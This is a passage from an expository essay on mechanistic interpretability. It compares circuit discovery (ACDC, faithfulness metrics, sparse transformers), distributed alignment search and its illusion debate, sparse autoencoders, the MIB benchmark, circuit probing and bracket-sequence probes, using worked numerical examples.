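This analysis took a great deal of manual work, and it depended on someone noticing the waves. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated one stage of such work with an algorithm called ACDC. The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour and a metric. One of their examples is the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the language model GPT-2 Small completes with 18 or a higher number. The metric is the probability of endings above 17 minus the probability of the rest.
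2. Choose contrasting prompts without the behaviour. Here these are similar sentences with a start year ending in 01, which gives the network no reason to avoid particular endings.
3. Choose the parts, such as attention heads and MLPs, and treat each connection from one part to a later one as an edge.
4. Start at the output and work backwards. For each edge, patch in the activation from the contrasting prompt. If the network's output changes by less than a chosen threshold, remove the edge for good.
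5. Test how well the remaining edges reproduce the behaviour.

ACDC carries out the fourth step. It usually measures the change with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, rather than with the task's metric. In the example about dates, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

ACDC's search can miss part of a circuit. Take the version of the two-bit network with a spare copy of a, so that h = (a, b, a) and the output is the larger of the two copies. Suppose a is 1 in every prompt and 0 in every contrasting prompt. ACDC first replaces the value the first unit sends to the output with 0. The third unit still sends a 1, so the output does not change and ACDC removes the first unit's edge. It also removes the second unit's edge, because b does not affect the output. Replacing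 the third unit's value now changes the output to 0, so ACDC keeps that edge and returns a circuit with one copy of a, although the network has two.

If ACDC had checked the units in the opposite order, it would have kept the first unit's edge instead. If *a* had been 0 in the prompts and 1 in the contrasting ones, it would have kept both edges, because replacing either copy would have raised the output to 1. The result therefore depends on the search order and the choice of contrasting prompts. Conmy and colleagues reported a real case in which the order mattered and found that their methods were very sensitive to the contrasting data.

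### Faithful, complete and minimal

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) judged whether such a circuit was good enough by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the full network when everything outside it is ablated. It is complete if it includes everything the network uses for the task. Researchers test this by removing the same parts from the circuit and the full network, which should still behave alike whichever parts are removed. A circuit is minimal if removing any part changes its behavior, though the change may appear only after certain other parts are removed.

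The one-copy circuit is faithful, since it outputs 1 whenever the network does on the chosen prompts. But it is not complete, because if we remove the third unit from both the network and the circuit, the network still outputs 1 using its other copy, while the circuit outputs 0. Adding the first unit makes the circuit complete. Both copies also pass the minimality test, because each one affects the output once the other is removed.

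Wang and colleagues applied the criteria to a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 Small should predict "Mary". Their circuit has 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. A full test of completeness would have to remove each of the about 67 million possible subsets of these heads, so in practice researchers can test only some. Wang and colleagues concluded that the criteria support their explanation but also reveal gaps in it.

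### How the ablation changes the score

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by comparing the logit of the right name with that of the wrong one:

faithfulness = 100 × (right − wrong in the circuit) / (right − wrong in the full network)

A score of 100% means that the circuit prefers the right name exactly as strongly as the full network does. Their circuit scored 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable settings, and some scores were above 100% or below 0%.

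Ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads. Filling in activations from contrasting prompts gave lower scores than filling in averages, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions the circuit leaves out. Ablating edges at specific positions best matches the original hypothesis, but its median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full network's did. Miller and colleagues also found that no two of seven earlier studies used the same method.

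The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is taken. Suppose the full network scores the right name 4 higher than the wrong one on one prompt and 0.1 higher on another, while the circuit scores it 3 and 0.5 higher. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Miller and colleagues found some prompts in the IOI data with percentages in the tens of thousands, so a circuit can have a good average and still behave quite differently from the network on many prompts.

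A circuit may also fail on slightly different prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests IOI circuits that keep 5% of GPT-2's edges. A circuit found on prompts with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on two-person prompts and −0.62 on three-person prompts. The low score on two-person prompts suggests that the failure was partly due to the search method.

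Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting an activation to zero removes everything it carries, while replacing it with an average, or with an activation from a contrasting prompt, removes only what varies between prompts. In the IOI task every prompt calls for a name, so the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. On this view, the circuits are answers to different questions, and neither is wrong. This seems right to me about the disagreement over ablations, but it does not account for the wide variation between prompts under a single method.

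### Tests on networks with known circuits

Researchers can check a search method directly on a model whose circuit they already know. Tracr provides such models by turning short programs into the weights of small transformers. One of these programs computes, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. Conmy and colleagues tried to recover its circuit with three search methods that used contrasting inputs, and none fully succeeded.

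Miller and colleagues found that the problem was the answer key, which listed the edges that matter under zero ablation. One of these edges runs from the input to an attention head, which takes only each token's position from it. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the edge's activation with one from another input changes nothing, while replacing it with zero breaks the program. When they used a key based on contrasting inputs instead, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

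Tracr networks are also unlike trained ones, since most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 more realistic transformers to follow known circuits, 85 from Tracr programs and one from a simplified version of the IOI circuit. They assigned each step of a program to a part of the network, patched the same step in the program and the network, and penalised the network whenever the two outputs differed. They also patched the parts with no assigned step and penalised any change in the output, because those parts could otherwise contribute to the computation.

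On 16 of these networks, ACDC clearly beat a method that learns which parts to keep by gradient descent (p ≈ 0.0004). Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate each patch's effect instead of running the patch, did poorly in its basic form, but a refined version came close to ACDC. Gupta and colleagues note that parts outside the assigned circuit can still add a constant to the output. The assigned circuits are therefore a better answer key for patches from other inputs than for zero ablation, for the same reason as in the Tracr example.

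*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) argues that researchers should judge a circuit by its faithfulness rather than by its overlap with a previously found circuit. A circuit with 19 of the 20 correct edges could still fail completely if the missing edge carries the answer to the output.

### Networks trained to have simple circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to train transformers whose circuits would be easier to read. They trained the models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. This leaves each neuron with few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

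They tested these networks on 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performed well when all other nodes were fixed at their average activation. The nodes were single neurons and channels, which are much finer units than the attention heads in the IOI circuit. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense networks with a similar loss on Python code.

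One circuit uses 12 nodes and 9 edges to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer has one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the prediction.

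Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the extra tokens in a very long nested list would dilute the average until the network mistakenly predicted one bracket instead of two. The full network made this mistake, and so did dense networks of similar ability. This is good evidence for the circuit, because the prediction concerned inputs outside the original task and the test used the network before any pruning.

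The search for small circuits can still be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple English stories and again found that sparse networks usually had smaller circuits. But the same search found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The search had evidently assembled a new mechanism from the network's parts.

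Drori also found nodes whose role changed once the search had removed the others. One responded to men's names in the full network and to women's names in the circuit. In another test, the network had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search used only prompts that paired a man with a woman, and many of the circuits it found failed almost completely when both people were of the same sex, although the full network was right 81% of the time.

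These results count against the search method more than against sparse training. Drori mostly replaced activations with zero, which gave smaller circuits, and suspects that replacing them with averages would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes in the circuit for choosing a pronoun. The bracket circuit is also better supported than its size alone would suggest, since it correctly predicted the full network's mistakes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some support for sparse training that does not depend on small circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense networks.

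However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense networks of similar ability, and they do not expect anyone to build leading models this way.

### Whether a probe result meets the standard

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a philosophical version of the circuit view's demand. They require an explanation to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation is about the network itself rather than the software around it, such as the code that picks tokens or calls tools. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the network rather than to useful fictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation traces the causes from input to output without gaps, and a falsifiable one could be shown to be wrong.

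A probe result is model-level, and it is falsifiable because the probe may do badly on held-out data. Whether it is ontic, meaning that it describes something that exists in the model, depends on what the probe is trained to predict. Othello-GPT has directions for "mine" and "yours", but the non-linear probe for black and white probably had to compute the colours itself.

The probe result fails the causal-mechanistic condition. By itself, it is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a statistically relevant explanation, in which X explains Y if knowing X changes the probability of Y. By this standard, temperature explains ice cream sales, but so does the number of shark attacks, as they point out. Successful edits improve the explanation by showing that the board is a cause of the predicted moves, but they don't explain how the model gets from the transcript to the board or from the board to the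 moves.

Many circuits fall short of the standard too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation must also predict activations at each layer that closely match the network's. The account of modular addition does this well, with formulas for the embeddings, most of the neurons and the logits. ACDC's 68 edges do not predict any activations, so they cannot be checked for explanatory faithfulness.

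An explanation can be faithful to a network's behaviour without being faithful to the steps that produce it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a tool that researchers use to trace circuits in language models. On a small logical task with a known circuit, the tool could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations. The resulting explanation matched the network's behaviour but left out the intermediate steps.

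### Knowing where without knowing what

Critics of circuits can add that a diagram may show where a computation happens without showing what it computes. Kästner and Crook distinguish decomposition, which breaks a behaviour down into simpler functions, from localisation, which assigns each function to a part of the system. A list of edges identifies parts but not their functions. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that ACDC automates the search, but that researchers must then propose and test what each part does. One way to do that is to train a probe on the part's activations.

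Defenders of the circuit view can reply that the diagram is only a first stage, and that 68 edges are much easier to study than 32,000. In the best cases, the modular-addition and quotation-mark circuits, researchers have gone on to state what every step does. These descriptions also have more support than a probe's target, which has to fit only the activations. The claim that a neuron detects the type of quotation mark, for example, has to fit the neuron's incoming weights, its activations and what the later attention head does with its signal.

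This reply is convincing for those circuits but harder to extend to others. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified diagram have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be difficult to trace without data from the task. So a researcher looking for the circuit may also have to start by guessing which variable matters, such as bracket depth.

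Some philosophers also question whether the lowest-level description is always the best one. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, agree that researchers must show what a component causes, but deny that a network has one true set of components. Biologists explain the same animal through its organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know, and each explanation can be mechanistic. By this reasoning, Othello-GPT's representation of the board could be a component just as an attention head could, as long as researchers can show what produces it and what it does.

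## The view that an explanation must locate the variable

A probe can read a variable that the network doesn't use, and a circuit diagram can show the right connections without showing what they carry. To avoid both problems, a middle position requires an explanation to name a variable, identify where the network holds it, and predict what the network will output if someone changes only that variable there. The explanation doesn't have to cover the rest of the circuit.

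Engineers reason this way about ordinary machines. Someone who thinks a register in a calculator holds the carry can overwrite it during a sum and predict which wrong answer will appear. She does not have to trace every transistor to be convincing. The test is hard to pass by accident because she must predict a specific answer, whereas someone running an ablation predicts only that the answers will get worse. If overwriting a variable merely damaged a network that adds modulo 113, the network would give the predicted wrong answer only about once in 113 tries. The network has 12,769 possible inputs, so there are about 163 million ways to copy a variable from one run into another, and each is a separate test.

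Supporters of this view accept that locating the variable does not explain how the network computes it. They answer that a researcher can search the previous layer in the same way for the quantities the network computes it from, and repeat this until the explanation is detailed enough for its purpose.

The edits to Othello-GPT's board come close to this standard, although their directions came from probes trained on labels. Researchers can also choose the direction from the start by its effect on the output.

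### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a method that does this, called distributed alignment search (DAS). *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes its general strategy as "what-then-where", because the researcher first states an algorithm and then searches the network for its variables. The steps are as follows:

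1. Write down an algorithm for the task, including its intermediate variables.
2. Choose a layer of the network, and decide how many dimensions each variable may occupy. The remaining dimensions are for everything that the algorithm leaves out.
3. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. Rotate both activation vectors with a matrix R, replace the base's values in the variable's dimensions with the source's values, rotate back, and let the base run continue.
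4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, which gives the output that the network should now produce.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent until the network's outputs match these predictions as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Report the proportion of swaps for which the two outputs match, known as interchange intervention accuracy.

We can work through one swap by hand. Take a network that adds three numbers x, y and z, and suppose the algorithm first computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z. Let the hidden layer have two units that mix these quantities:

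h = (0.8S − 0.6z, 0.6S + 0.8z)

The output is 0.2 times the first unit plus 1.4 times the second, which comes to S + z.

The base input is 1, 2, 4, so S = 3, z = 4, h = (0, 5) and the output is 7. The source input is 5, 3, 2, so S = 8, z = 2, h = (5.2, 6.4) and the output is 10. If we give the base run the source's value of S, the algorithm predicts 8 + 4 = 12.

Swapping single units does not produce the predicted output of 12. Copying the first unit from the source gives h = (5.2, 5) and an output of 8.04, while copying the second gives h = (0, 6.4) and an output of 8.96. The correct rotation computes S = 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ and z = −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂, so the base becomes (3, 4) and the source becomes (8, 2). Copying S from the source into the base gives (8, 4). Rotating back gives h = (4, 8), and the output is 0.2 × 4 + 1.4 × 8 = 12.

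The method can also provide evidence against a proposed algorithm. Suppose someone claims that the network computes y + z first and then adds x. Swapping y + z should then give 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. But the hidden layer depends on x and y only through their sum, so no rotation can replace y while keeping x. This algorithm also adds three numbers perfectly, but its score over many pairs would be poor, though some swaps might match by coincidence.

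The researcher has to guess the number of dimensions in step 2. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which learns this number through a mask while it learns the rotation.

### What a perfect score can hide

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small three-layer network. The network takes four objects, w, x, y and z, and should output "true" if the pairs (w, x) and (y, z) are both equal or both unequal. For example, A A B B and A B C D are true, while A B C C is false. The network solved the task perfectly. The natural algorithm checks whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the two results.

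Geiger and colleagues found a rotation of a 16-neuron first layer, with eight rotated dimensions for each equality, that matched this algorithm on 100% of swaps. A brute-force search over groups of unrotated neurons reached only 60%, close to the 50% expected by chance. An algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the identity of w also solves the task, but it scored 52% under DAS.

They then tested whether the subspace found for w = x really encodes equality, by learning a second rotation inside it and looking for the identity of w. The score was again near chance, so this subspace does not simply store the objects for a later layer to compare.

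BERT, a language model, failed the same check. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned it to decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, where the sentences differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". Using DAS, they found a perfect match for an algorithm with one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. But the subspace for the first variable split almost perfectly (97 to 98%) into the identities of the two words. They therefore call it a "data structure" containing two words rather than a representation of the relation between them.

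A layer can thus score perfectly when it holds only the inputs to a variable and the network has not yet computed the variable. Suppose a layer holds three bits a, b and c in separate units, and later layers output a XOR b XOR c. If we replace the values of a and b with those from another input, the output changes exactly as it would in an algorithm with the variable a XOR b. Yet a linear probe could not read a XOR b from this layer.

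DAS can also find structure that training did not create. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that performed at chance on the equality task. DAS scored no better than chance on small networks, but its score rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They take this as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour from random structure. The rise also means that a good score in a very wide layer is weak evidence unless the same search does much worse on an untrained network.

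### The subspace-patching illusion

A more serious objection is that a swap can have the predicted effect along a direction that does not normally carry the variable to the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first unit's output weight is zero. The second unit could affect the output but is zero for every input, so only the third carries the input through. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, we can patch along the direction (1, 1, 0), which is halfway between the first two units. The source is higher than the base by 4 in the first unit and by 0 in the second. Patching spreads this difference evenly, adding 2 to each, so h changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the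 same as we would get by swapping the third unit.

The swap succeeds because it takes information from a unit that has no effect and uses it to activate one that is normally idle. Interchange intervention accuracy would be 100% for both this direction and the third unit.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task, in which the model should name the person mentioned only once. Earlier work by Wang and colleagues had found that some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two names comes first, and heads in later layers use this signal to pick a name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name order among this MLP's neurons, and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders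 and measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell. A fall of 100% removes the preference on average, and a larger fall reverses it.

| Patched activations | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Part of that direction that the next step reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The direction in the residual stream passes every test. In the MLP, patching one direction cuts the preference almost in half, but patching all the neurons, which includes this direction, slightly strengthens it. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero also eliminates most of the effect. Many such directions are possible because these weights map 3,072 neurons to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so they map at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. Makelov and colleagues found a direction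 with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

They expect such directions in most MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream. So they recommend running DAS on the residual stream, which every earlier signal at that position has to pass through, and checking the result by other means.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, and a distributed representation can include some of these directions. Wu and colleagues consider the supposed illusions to be facts about the network's geometry that a good method should discover.

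Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. They apply it to the third unit in the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine. Removing the part of this direction that is orthogonal to the output weights leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify the third unit as an illusion.

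However, this calculation depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. If we rescale it to length one, the patch gives the full 5 and the third unit passes. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the drop larger, but the arithmetic shows the opposite. Rescaling does not fix the test, because the direction (1, 1, 0) now passes too. With a single output, the output weights respond to only one direction, so every direction that affects the output leaves the same remainder. The copying network therefore cannot show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the network's division into genuine and idle directions is artificial, since rotating the hidden layer can exchange their roles.

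The dispute about GPT-2 is partly about how to measure success. The MLP direction made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues interpret 4.2% as a failure to find anything, because they regularly see much higher scores, such as about 85% for a reasoning task in a larger model. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that consistently shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the final choice.

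Wu and colleagues are right that a direction can include components that later weights ignore. But the result with random weights is strong evidence that a successful patch alone cannot show what training put in an MLP. To locate a variable, researchers also need to show that the chosen place carries it when nobody intervenes. Makelov and colleagues did this for the residual stream by showing that the attention heads that signal name order write to the direction DAS found. They could check this because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the circuit.

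### Features without labels

DAS can find only variables that a researcher has thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) proposes features without being given any. It is a small network trained to copy activation vectors through a much longer list of numbers, most of which must be zero. In its basic form, it computes

f = max(0, Wh + c), ĥ = Df + d

where h is the activation vector, f is the list of feature values and ĥ is the reconstruction. Each column of D is one feature's direction. Training reduces the squared difference between h and ĥ, plus a penalty on the sum of the feature values. The penalty encourages the SAE to rebuild each vector from only a few directions, in the hope that each direction will correspond to something a person can recognise.

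A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could reveal variables that nobody expected, such as the "flipped" direction in Othello-GPT. But its training objective does not include the network's output. In the two-bit network, an SAE would need to represent the unused bit b to reconstruct the hidden layer. Researchers still have to work out what each feature means and test whether changing it has the predicted effect.

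### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares these approaches on shared tasks and models. It has one track for finding circuits and another for locating variables.

The circuit track measures faithfulness for circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, and takes the area between the resulting curve and perfect faithfulness, so a score of 0 is best. On the indirect object task in the small model Qwen-2.5, random circuits scored 0.72, basic edge attribution patching scored 0.15, and a version that averages gradients over several steps scored 0.02. This last method did best overall. Patching every edge exactly scored 0.49 on the same model, although it should be more accurate than estimating the effects and scored 0.02 on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on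 too few examples, and that testing edges one at a time poorly predicts what happens when many are removed together.

The track for variables uses the same kind of swap as DAS. In one example, the base input is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. Only the base has a carry, so replacing its carry value with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32.

DAS learns new directions for each variable. The other methods start with existing units (neurons, SAE features, or principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation) and learn which to swap. The simplest baseline swaps the whole vector. The table gives the percentage of successful swaps averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

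| Method | Position of the right choice, Gemma-2 | Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |
| Neurons | 63 (84) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |
| Principal components | 52 (81) | 63 (70) | 37 (56) | 32 (44) |
| SAE features | 51 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) | 32 (44) |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) | 29 (35) |

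DAS was usually best, which is unsurprising because it is the only method that learns its directions from the hypothesised algorithm. SAE features did no better than neurons. Both methods had the same help in choosing what to swap, so the SAE's directions apparently did not separate these variables any better than the network's own units did. The benchmark does not test whether SAEs can find variables that nobody has hypothesised.

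No method convincingly found the carry. The results for Gemma-2 were at chance, and those for Llama-3.1 were only slightly better. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use a carry at all, or may represent it in a form that a rotation cannot isolate, and a failed search does not show which explanation is right.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on later entries to the benchmark. Methods with non-linear steps located variables substantially better, and combining several methods improved circuits. The non-linear results call for some caution, because an unrestricted map can be made to fit any algorithm.

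### Circuit probing

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, locate a variable in the network's weights instead of its activations. Their method combines a probe with a search for a circuit. Like a probe, it starts with labels for a hypothesised variable. It then keeps the original weights fixed and trains a binary mask that switches off some of the neurons in one attention or MLP block, instead of training a new classifier on the activations.

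The training objective rewards masks that make the block's outputs point in similar directions when inputs share a value of the variable, and in different directions when they don't. A penalty on the number of neurons kept favours small circuits. To test the resulting circuit, Lepori and colleagues store one output vector for each value and classify new inputs by the nearest stored vector. They also ablate the circuit by removing the neurons that the mask kept and restoring the rest.

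Their first experiment tested which of two algorithms a one-layer transformer had learned for a² − b² modulo 113. It could square the two numbers and subtract, or compute (a + b) × (a − b), which gives the same answer. The table shows the results for the transformer's attention block in percentages.

| Test | a² | −b² | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit probe accuracy | 99 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
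| Linear probe accuracy | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-linear probe accuracy | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Successful swaps with Boundless DAS | 98 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Task accuracy after ablating the circuit | 0.8 | 0.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Task accuracy after amnesic probing | 1.8 | 1.8 | 35.3 | 35.2 |

The evidence from all the probes and from DAS favours squaring and subtracting. For a + b and a − b, the mask removed every neuron, so there was no circuit to ablate and accuracy stayed at 100%. The circuits for a² and −b² each contained about 53% of the block's parameters. Further training gave independent support for squaring and subtracting, because the network learned to compute a² faster than an untrained network did, but learned a + b more slowly.

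Amnesic probing (last row) erases everything that a linear probe could read about a variable. Erasing a + b cut accuracy to 35% even though no probe could read a + b, so the erasure must have damaged something else. Lepori and colleagues also tried adjusting activations until a probe's answer changed, but these edits almost never produced the output that the new value should give.

The second experiment used two tasks. Each input contained the numbers a, b and c and a marker for the task. Both tasks required the remainder of a after division by 29. Task 1 also required the remainder of b after division by 31, and Task 2 also required the remainder of c after division by 23. For each task, circuit probes and linear probes found only the two required variables, while the non-linear probe also found the irrelevant one.

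Lepori and colleagues then removed one variable at a time to see whether the network used separate parts for the two tasks. They ablated circuit weights only in the weight matrix where the circuits for b and c differed clearly. The table shows the remaining accuracy.

| Variable removed | Circuit ablated: Task 1 | Circuit ablated: Task 2 | Amnesic probing: Task 1 | Amnesic probing: Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
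| a, found on Task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| b, found on Task 1 | 3.2% | 28.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| a, found on Task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| c, found on Task 2 | 48% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 4.5% |

Ablating the circuit for a ruins both tasks, even when the mask was trained on only one of them, so the tasks seem to share it. Ablating the circuit for b or c damages the task that depends on it more than the other task. This separation is partial, since the other task still falls to 28% or 48%, but amnesic probing does not show the separation at all.

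In the third experiment, the network learned a² + b modulo 113 and showed grokking. Its accuracy on new examples rose slowly for 10,000 passes through the data and was nearly perfect by 17,500. Circuit probing accuracy for a² rose gradually and passed 90% before the 10,000th pass, so the circuit formed before the jump in accuracy, as it had for modular addition. Linear and non-linear probes could decode a² almost from the start of training.

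Any probe that can identify the variable a can learn which square goes with it. As a control, Lepori and colleagues probed for b², which this task never needs. Linear and non-linear probes scored 100% on the trained network, while circuit probing scored 54.9%. Chance is about 50% because two numbers usually share each square (2² and 111² both equal 4 modulo 113), and a classifier that only recognises the stored number gets one of the two right. DAS also showed that a² became more important during training and that b² never mattered.

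This control also shows that a linear probe could have found a² in the first experiment whichever algorithm the network used, as long as the activations still identified a. The probe's failure to find a + b was more informative.

Ablation is useful evidence only if the circuit first passes the probing test. Removing the supposed circuit for b² destroyed the network's accuracy on a² + b, even though the task does not involve b². Lepori and colleagues argue that the mask had not found a circuit that computes b², so the effect of removing it is unpredictable. Even when a circuit passes the test, ablation cannot show what the network would output for a different value of the variable. Circuit probing cannot substitute another value, because researchers do not yet know how several circuits in one block combine to produce the block's output. Its advantage over DAS is that it needs a hypothesis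 about only one variable, not a complete algorithm.

This makes it easier to use on language, where nobody can write down the full algorithm. Lepori and colleagues looked in GPT-2 Small for a circuit that computes whether the subject is singular or plural, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". They also studied reflexive pronouns, such as "themselves". In both cases, ablating a circuit in the attention block of layer 6 made the model much worse at choosing the right form, including in sentences with more distracting nouns than those used to find the circuit. Ablating equally many random neurons outside the circuit did no harm. The two circuits overlapped very little, despite being in the same block. Linear probes could detect singular or plural from early layers to the end, so they gave no reason to single out layer 6.

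The result for reflexive pronouns was similar in layer 7 of the larger GPT-2 Medium. For subject-verb agreement, no single ablation had much effect. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several circuits may compute the same information redundantly. They warn that circuit probing can provide evidence that a model carries out a computation but cannot yet show that it does not.

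## Whether information that can be read is information that is used

The two-bit network shows that a probe can read information that has no effect on the output. But that network has an idle unit by design, and training might not tend to preserve information that the output doesn't depend on. Transformers trained on nested brackets are a good way to test this.

### Depth in bracket sequences

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval trained small transformers to continue strings of nested brackets. Their basic task has 20 types of bracket and allows up to 10 open brackets at a time. The networks have two layers with one attention head each, and the largest basic network has a residual stream of 64 numbers and about 135,000 parameters. To close a bracket correctly, a network must find the most recent bracket that is still open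 (the top of the stack) and predict the matching closing bracket. The score counts only closing brackets at least 10 positions after their opening brackets, and the basic networks got 98.2 to 100% of these right.

Sharma and colleagues fitted linear probes to the output of the final layer to look for three variables: the depth, the type of the top bracket, and the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. In the 64-number network, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. A classifier for the top bracket was always right.

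They then removed the probes' directions from the residual stream. Removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on four harder versions of the task. For distance, they removed subspaces of increasing size and compared each with random subspaces of the same size. They also blocked the second-layer head's attention to the top bracket, which normally receives about 98% of that attention, and compared this with blocking attention to a random position.

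| What they removed | Accuracy lost | Accuracy lost with a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, 2 dimensions | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| Distance, 8 dimensions | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| Distance, 16 dimensions | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| Distance, 32 dimensions | 0.458 | 0.751 |
| Attention to the top bracket | 0.967 | 0.014 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network relies on attention to the top bracket, and that depth and distance are readable but not causally necessary.

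The evidence about distance is weaker than the table suggests, because the probe could hardly predict distance. Its predictions were worse than always guessing the average (R² = −0.17). Surprisingly, removing random subspaces also did more harm than removing the probe's own. A random subspace with 8 of the 64 dimensions overlaps a little with everything in the stream, including the type of the top bracket, whereas the distance subspace may largely miss what the output depends on. Depth is a better test case because the probe explained 71 to 89% of its variance on the harder tasks. Even there, removing the depth subspace changed nothing.

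### Ablating a variable too late

The location of the ablation could explain this result. Sharma and colleagues probed the final layer's output, and their description implies that they removed the directions there too. Only the output layer comes after that point, so the ablation tests whether the output layer uses depth directly. Depth is not needed there, because the right closing bracket depends only on the top of the stack.

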